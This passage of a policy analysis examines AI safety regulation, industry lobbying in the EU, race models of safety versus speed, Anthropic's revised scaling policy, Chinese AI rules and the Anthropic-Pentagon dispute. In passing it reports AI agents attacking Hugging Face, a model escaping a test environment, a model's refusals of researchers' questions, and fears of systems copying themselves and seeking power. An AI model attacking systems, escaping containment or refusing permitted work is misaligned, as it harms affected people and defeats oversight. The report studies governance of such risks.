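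Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, argues that access was unequal despite these numbers. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, and nearly half of the companies invited were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In the meetings they could attend, participants submitted questions through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission did not reply to the researchers before publication.

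The Commission had also hired three consultancies to help run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. An expert on conflicts of interest told the researchers that such ties may be problematic but are not automatically a conflict. The researchers do not report that any summary was slanted, which would be better evidence.

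The drafts themselves are more revealing.

| Issue | Second draft | Request by Google and Microsoft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Make it optional | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Check that they respect copyright | Objected that this would reverse the burden of proof | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
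| Copyright infringement by the model | Prohibited | Objected to the copyright measures generally | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

The two companies used identical wording on discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated, although both could have copied a trade association's text. The final Code keeps a similar split. Every developer of the most advanced models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have much more discretion in deciding whether their models pose one.

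The provisions on outside testing survived better. A non-profit representative told the researchers that companies had resisted external evaluation, but said this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The final Code still calls for independent evaluators to test the most advanced models, unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often, since few organisations can do this work.

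The change on discrimination is the strongest candidate for capture in the EU, because two companies made a specific request and the experts granted it in the next draft. But the experts may have agreed with the companies on the law, since the Act links systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities and much simpler models can discriminate. Companies also complained generally that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Project DisCo, a blog run by the trade group CCIA, said that the drafting "went off track". The experts' notes on why they moved discrimination would help settle whether this was capture.

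The harm is smaller than the campaigners suggest, because the Code of Practice does not replace the AI Act. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, and the Commission still lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced developers must address. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts diluted the Code until protections for human rights were optional, but this describes the Code better than the Act.

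### Who signed, and why it mattered

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, which gave the companies leverage they did not have over the Act. A code that no large developer signed would have been worth little, so a civil society representative thought the drafters would give companies "enough to get them to sign". Early in 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. The opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accuses the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

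After the final text of the Code appeared in July 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta's refusal shows that the concessions did not satisfy every incumbent. xAI's choice suggests that companies objected to other parts of the Code more than to its safety duties, which fits the non-profit representative's account of the drafting. A signature is harder to interpret, since a company may sign because the Code requires little of it or because it wants a predictable way to show regulators that it complies. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act.

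### The delay to the high-risk rules

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. When companies asked for a delay in July 2025, the Commission said there would not be one "at this time", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amended law to 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

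Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) collects the industry's requests. The table compares three of them with the law before and after it changed. The new dates come from National Law Review and Help Net Security, and the change on bias comes from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
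| DigitalEurope: delay high-risk duties until 12 months after the standards appear | Most start in August 2026 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Meta: pause the whole Act | Enforcement for general-purpose models starts in August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Google: let developers use sensitive personal data to detect bias in any AI system | Allowed only for high-risk systems | Allowed more widely |

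The industry obtained a 16-month delay for uses such as hiring, education and credit, but not the general pause that Meta wanted. Legislators also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Lobbying probably contributed to the delay. The technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, and trade associations had asked in writing for the delay. But the standards were late, so without the delay companies would have had to comply before knowing what regulators would accept. The Commission had also been promising lighter rules since early 2025 to make Europe more competitive, and the US government was pressing for them too. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the Code.

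To weigh these causes, researchers could find out when Commission officials first concluded that the standards would be late and how long a delay they thought necessary. If officials had planned on six months and then granted 16 after the trade associations' requests, the late standards alone would not easily explain the extra ten. On the present evidence, the case meets the first part of the three-part test and probably the second. The public lost some protection against biased decisions, but less than 16 months' worth if regulators could not have enforced the duties properly without standards.

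The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office began to enforce on 2 August. The office can demand documents, test models and impose fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had reported criticism that enforcement was too slow and short of resources. Companies that failed to weaken these rules in the text could still benefit if the office lacks the staff to enforce them.

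## How an unregulated rival changes the case for regulation

Opponents of AI safety rules in Washington and in Europe have often argued that a foreign competitor would not have to follow them. President Trump backed a ban on state AI laws, warning that China would otherwise catch up, and French and German ministers wanted a European company that could compete with the American ones. If the argument is right, a company that got a rule weakened may have spared the public a greater danger. A charge of capture would then fail the third part of the three-part test, harm to the public.

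Domestic rules bind only domestic firms. If the rules slow those firms, an AI programme that a foreign government funds, directs or uses for its own purposes may build the most capable systems first. If that programme takes fewer precautions, the total risk of a disaster may rise even though every domestic firm has become safer.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and collects examples of it from officials and companies. OpenAI, for instance, told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The calculations here assume, without testing it, that Chinese developers work without rules.

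### A formula for total risk

Assume that the chance of a disaster depends on who leads in AI, and let *p* be the chance that the rival leads. Then

Total risk = (1 − *p*) × risk from domestic leaders + *p* × risk from the rival

Suppose that, without rules, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent if a domestic firm leads and 15 per cent if the rival leads. Suppose also that the rival's chance of leading, *p*, is 20 per cent. Total risk is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 11 per cent. Now suppose that rules cut the domestic risk to 5 per cent but may also slow domestic firms, which would raise *p*. The table shows the result for this rival and for a more dangerous one. All the numbers are illustrative.

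| | Rival's risk is 15% | Rival's risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, *p* = 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Rules, *p* = 20% | 7% | 10% |
| Rules, *p* = 40% | 9% | 15% |
| Rules, *p* = 60% | 11% | 20% |

With the first rival, the rules reduce total risk unless *p* rises above 60 per cent. With the second, the break-even value is 36 per cent. In general, if *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the domestic risk before and after the rules, *r* is the rival's risk and *p*₀ is the rival's original chance of leading, then

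break-even *p* = (*d*₀ − *d*₁ + *p*₀(*r* − *d*₀)) / (*r* − *d*₁)

If *r* equals *d*₀, the rival is only as dangerous as domestic firms were before the rules, and the break-even value is 100 per cent. Even if the rival were certain to take the lead, total risk would only return to its earlier level. The rules can therefore raise total risk only if the rival is more dangerous than domestic firms would be without rules, and the rival's lack of rules is not enough to establish that.

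Rules that reduce risk only slightly are harder to justify. If they cut domestic risk only from 10 to 9 per cent, the break-even value drops from 60 to 33 per cent with the first rival, and from 36 to 24 per cent with the second. A rule that consists mostly of paperwork is therefore justified only if it slows development very little.

The formula leaves out the harm of losing the lead itself. Many people in the United States would consider Chinese dominance in AI a serious loss even if no disaster followed, because of what it could mean for military power and political freedom. Suppose they would accept 15 extra percentage points of disaster risk to avoid it. Adding those points to the first rival's 15 per cent gives the right-hand column of the table. Rules that raise *p* from 20 to 40 per cent would then reduce the risk of disaster from 11 to 9 per cent but increase the total expected loss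 from 14 to 15. Two people who agree on every technical estimate can therefore disagree about the rules if one fears the rival's victory more.

The formula also assumes that only the leader can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack did not depend on which company was ahead. If developers in second or third place can also do great damage, domestic rules reduce the risk from domestic firms no matter who leads, and the case for those rules is stronger than the formula implies.

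### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Holding *p* and each side's risk fixed leaves out how competitors react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of those reactions, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety offsets one unit of capability. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

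In this model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The researchers call *e* enmity, and it represents the harm of losing the lead. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

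*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
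|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. So does a greater role for skill (a higher *μ*), because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Information raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak gambles on speed, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts its own precautions. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

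The model has no government, but one is easy to add. Two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5. If a law makes one of them raise it to 0.7, the other team's chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 per cent, as opponents of regulation fear. But total risk falls from 50 to about 44 per cent, because the unregulated team is no less careful than before. If that team can then adjust, it raises its own safety level to about 0.62, because a slower opponent gives it less reason to take risks. Total risk then drops to about 34 per cent.

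This result assumes that the unregulated team fears a disaster as much as the regulated one does. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary, or expects the harm to fall on other countries, would use its new advantage for speed rather than safety. The dispute is therefore partly about the rival's beliefs, which few people outside its government can observe.

### Races with a regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a race that includes regulators. They build on an earlier model in which a company that skips safety work develops AI *v* times as fast, but with a probability *q* of disaster. Two reckless companies reach the prize sooner than two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *q*. If the cost of precautions is small, both do better by being careful when

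(1 − *q*) × *v* < 1

If recklessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, caution is better for both companies once *q* is above 33 per cent. But each worries that the other will race ahead, and in the model they settle on caution only when *q* is above about 78 per cent. Bova and colleagues call the range between those values the "dilemma zone", where a regulator can make both companies better off. Below 33 per cent, they would describe compulsory caution as over-regulation, because it delays a valuable technology. That label depends on counting only the companies' gains and losses. If bystanders would suffer too, caution is worthwhile at a lower *q*.

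If the government pays private regulators only for each violation they catch, a regulator good enough to deter violations earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe conduct they should have found.

The case for regulation assumes a single government that can force every company to accept a regulator. Without one, the conclusion can reverse. No domestic regulator can slow a foreign programme, and in this model a careful company always loses to a reckless one that nobody catches, so rules for one side alone would let the other side win. But the model exaggerates this danger because even a tiny speed advantage decides the winner. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the same advantage only changes the odds of winning.

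Abiri cites a model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime with nearly the opposite result. They compared regulatory strategies across the United States, the EU, the UK, Russia and China. Minimal regulation never gave consumers the best outcome, and strict regulation became the best choice when foreign competition was strong. However, they measured consumer welfare, so the result does not settle what a government should do about catastrophic risk or military power.

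### Do safety rules slow companies down?

Every version of the argument needs rules to cost speed, and how much they cost changes the outcome. Suppose each unit of safety in the Armstrong model costs *k* units of progress instead of one. When teams know nobody's capability, the equilibrium becomes

*s* = *μ*/(*ken*)

In the two-team example with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, halving *k* raises the teams' safety from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk. Real companies would not become perfectly safe, but they would plausibly take more precautions, even in a race, if those precautions slowed them down less.

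Abiri argues, mostly from examples in other industries, that good rules need not slow companies at all. Britain's financial regulator was 40 per cent faster than usual in approving the sale of products that firms had tested under its supervision. The median US review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms beginning in 1992 gave the regulator more money and fixed timetables. These examples show that a well-run approval system is faster than a badly run one, but a company that needs no approval would be faster still.

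He is more convincing on Europe, where he relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford. She attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, and much less to digital regulation. But his article also includes a clear case of delay in China, where a compulsory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

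None of this measures how much a safety rule delays a frontier model, but some rules clearly cause more delay than others. The quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken each company about eight weeks of one employee's time a year, by the official estimate. Even several times that much work would hardly affect when a model was ready. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents would also cause little delay. By contrast, the waiting period that Amodei proposed for new models is meant to delay their release by weeks, and a licensing requirement can delay it for as long as the licensing office takes to decide.

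Safeguards on a finished model fall in between. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it managed this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no figure. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the filters needed contributions from many parts of the company, and he is unsure they were worth all the effort. He suggests that companies first adopt measures that do not slow them down, and that governments can then require these measures of everyone.

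### Rules that protect a lead

Some safety rules make a rival less likely to catch up. A spy who steals a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, gives the rival in one day what may have taken the developer years. Suppose a company is six months ahead and has a 30 per cent chance of a theft that would wipe out its lead. Its expected lead is 0.7 × 6, or 4.2 months. If a security rule slows the company by a month but cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, its expected lead rises to 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 months.

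Moderate security fits well with staying ahead, but the strongest security could make a company lose its lead unless the government helps. RAND has described five levels of security for model weights, and it considers the highest, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed thieves within about two years, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on the weights drew attention away from many ordinary weaknesses in its security. A company that cites the Chinese threat to oppose all regulation has a weak argument against moderate security rules, since that threat is the main reason to have them.

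A country can also give up part of its lead to take more precautions. If its developers are six months ahead, they can use three months for testing and still be first. The Armstrong model supports this. When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the gap between the leader and the second team, so doubling the gap doubles the leader's precautions, up to complete safety.

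But the team in second place is often a domestic competitor. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader among them may have no time to spare even if all of them are well ahead of China. A company that slows down to be careful may lose its place to another American firm. A law that applies to all of them, or a lawful agreement between them, would let them all slow down, using some of the country's lead over China, without changing their order. As long as the delay is shorter than that lead, a slower foreign rival is a reason to regulate now, while the lead lasts.

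### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Anthropic applied this reasoning to itself in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, had implied that the company would stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive gave TIME the same reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

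The old commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version also let it do so if any competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

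The new policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
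| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |

In the first promise, Anthropic commits to using any lead over its competitors to proceed more cautiously. But it does not promise any delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation it says it is preparing for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi complains that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is in the lead, though he acknowledges that it also plans to match competitors' strong safety measures. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do, so the dispute is about the stronger safeguards that future models may need.

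Karnofsky says the change primarily corrects design flaws in the old policy. He writes that some of its goals were out of reach and that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the dangerous thresholds, since admitting that they had would have forced a costly pause. This is a serious argument against any rigid commitment, including legal ones that rely on a company's own tests.

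He also addresses *p*, arguing that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He doesn't expect a pause to persuade many people, because a company can run tests and still be unable to show whether a model is safe or dangerous, and outsiders might see the pause as a false alarm.

The argument about *p* is incomplete because Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much a pause would raise a careless competitor's chance of leading, or of how much more dangerous that competitor would be. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a pause would pass the break-even point. Anthropic also earns money by continuing, which gives it a reason to find the argument persuasive. In November, it decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, which suggests that a company near the front can slow down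 somewhat on its own. Since April, its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause even when its rules do not require it, according to an update log (Anthropic, 2026).

Many of the competitors in this reasoning are American companies that Congress could regulate, so Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is also an argument for a law that binds them all. The policy itself describes outside oversight of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations, and it calls for countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

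### Competition between governments

Governments face the same problem with one another, and no higher authority can bind them all. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. The essay considers this rational for small countries, since they cannot set the terms of a global industry.

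Governments fear that companies will move abroad and that a foreign programme will overtake domestic companies. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters, though it linked the trend to funding and talent and measured intentions rather than actual moves. A government with a large market can limit the loss from such moves by attaching its rules to sales. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that wants European customers, wherever its offices are. But rules on sales do nothing about a foreign programme that serves only its own government.

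An agreement would deal with the second problem. If both sides adopted rules that cut their risk to 5 per cent, total risk in the earlier example would be 5 per cent whichever side led. But each government would still want to lead, and would gain by breaking the agreement if the other could not detect it. So far governments have agreed on very little. At a British summit in 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, but according to Abiri its only binding commitment was to meet again.

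He reports that Washington has rejected global limits, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them, while Beijing opposes any framework that might hold back Chinese AI. Scholars he cites think this rivalry helped persuade Beijing to soften its 2023 rules for generative AI before they took effect. A Chinese official who believes that American companies face weaker rules can also apply the formula for total risk, with the United States as the rival.

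## Whether state-backed AI programmes are unconstrained

China regulates its AI companies, in some respects more tightly than the United States does. But the rules it enforces mostly concern the content models may produce for the public, and its rules on catastrophic risk are newer and vaguer. Armed forces are largely exempt from civilian AI rules in China, the United States and Europe.

### State support and military use in China

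A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the government pays for part of the effort. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). The East Data, West Computing programme, which began in 2022, is developing eight national computing hubs, partly to move data processing to western regions where power is cheap. Some cities also give start-ups vouchers for computing time.

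Private companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, build most of the leading Chinese models and compete with one another for ordinary customers. American developers are therefore racing mainly against commercial rivals that receive government help, not against a state laboratory.

The military can still use what these companies make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an adversary does. The army does not need its own frontier model for this. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama for intelligence work. A 2017 law also obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, which makes it hard for a company to refuse.

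### Content rules and safety rules

The table lists the main Chinese rules that apply to AI developers.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | In force since March 2022 | Register recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion | Content, consumer protection |
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering such a model to the public | Content |
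| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Deception |
| Rules on human-like services | In force since July 2026 | Protect users of companion chatbots | Dependence, minors |
| Safety governance framework | Guidance, 2024, revised 2025 | Assess and manage a wide range of risks | Includes loss of control |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Includes loss of control |
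| Agent safety standard | Drafting has begun | Mandatory safety requirements | Agent safety |

The enforced rules include a security assessment for generative AI. Its technical standard, from February 2024, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. None of the 31 is a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

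Companies cannot ignore these rules. The cyberspace regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and the compulsory assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot. Shortly before the rules on human-like services took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. Such rules can slow a Chinese developer without making a catastrophe much less likely, so they should ease American concern about losing the lead a little, but hardly ease concern about what a Chinese developer in the lead might build.

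The generative AI measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of the models they use internally.

China has begun to write rules for more serious dangers. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, its safety framework recognises that an advanced system might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, says the May policy on agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy tells developers to improve their ability to discover and stop improper behaviour, and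 says users should keep the final decision. The duty to improve is hard to enforce, however, because it sets no level that a developer has to reach.

The mandatory standard could be much stronger. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark for large models, though the concerns it mentions are data leaks and false answers. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated summary of news reports that needs confirmation, says officials are planning wider standards and legislation but have given no date. The government listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

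In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. As with the White House Accord, a company can break these commitments without paying a fine.

Chinese developers face fewer enforceable duties on catastrophic risk than large American developers do under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Neither country has a comprehensive national law on the subject. Chinese models also pose this danger. The Tribune reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute in August. The model's parameters are public, so Beijing could not recall existing copies by adopting a rule later.

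### Chinese companies and their regulators

China's regulators also change rules in ways that suit developers. The clearest example is the generative AI measures, which the government published as a draft in April 2023 and in final form that July.

| Issue | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
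| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users | Must provide their real identity | Requirement removed |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fines; existing laws apply |

No developer could have guaranteed that all its training data was true, so regulators had a good reason to change that clause regardless of who complained. Companies and scholars criticised the draft, but the record does not show which comments led to which changes. The government also wanted economic growth and feared falling behind the United States. The changes made compliance cheaper for companies, but the government kept political control by retaining the security assessment and the duty to uphold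 socialist values.

The evidence that a company influenced the terms of debate is more specific. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced the phrase "deep synthesis", a neutral name for the technology behind deepfakes, to the company Tencent. Regulators later used the phrase in the title of their 2022 rules on the subject. This shows that Tencent influenced the regulators' vocabulary, but adopting its term did not in itself weaken the duties the rules impose.

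The 2023 case meets the second part of the three-part test because the text changed. Influence is plausible but poorly documented, and harm is doubtful. Dropping the identity requirement probably benefited users. The exemption for unpublished research is more serious because it excluded the models that could be most dangerous from the rules, although the draft's assessment would mainly have checked their output.

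### Military exemptions in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by private contractors or public bodies. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still follow the Act for the civilian version.

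European governments apply other rules to exempt systems. An international treaty requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it, and NATO's 2021 principles call for military AI that people can understand and switch off. The principles are not binding, and neither they nor the treaty gives civilian AI regulators power to inspect military systems.

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

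The department is expanding its use of such systems. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them. The United States, much like China, therefore has a state-backed AI programme that mostly writes its own rules.

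### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit a military programme through its contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and the company refused two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that when talks failed, Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department could then stop its contractors from using Claude in defence work. It based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

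In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the two statutes, finding no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one.

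The courts reached different results mainly because they read the two statutes differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court required only a reasonable fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation, not proof of bad intent. Officials based this fear on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

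The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander cannot depend on a tool that may stop working during a battle. That argument justifies buying from someone else, but it does not as easily justify barring contractors from using Claude on defence work, especially when the disputed limits covered only two uses.

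In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials also object that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the decision could extend to other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

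By November the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

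In this case the government resisted a company's limits instead of adopting its wishes, so it was not regulatory capture. However, the case weakens the idea that only foreign governments run military AI without outside constraints. An American company can refuse and go to court, which would be far harder for a Chinese one. But the government can replace the company that refuses unless other suppliers insist on the same limits.

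### Who warns that regulation would help China

Many people who would gain from lighter rules give this warning. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, quoted by Abiri, Google described a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and later opposed SB 1047, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance.

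David Sacks, who accused Amodei of seeking a cartel, is a venture capitalist. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that he blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. Trump does not sell AI models, but he wants credit for economic growth, and AI investment has driven much of it.

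Companies' views on regulation have also changed with the politics. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, links the industry's retreat from its 2023 support for regulation to Washington's turn against rules. The threat from China changed much less over the same period. Birhane and colleagues found that the national interest was among the three most common justifications in their sample of news articles, though their count does not show whether anyone using it was wrong.

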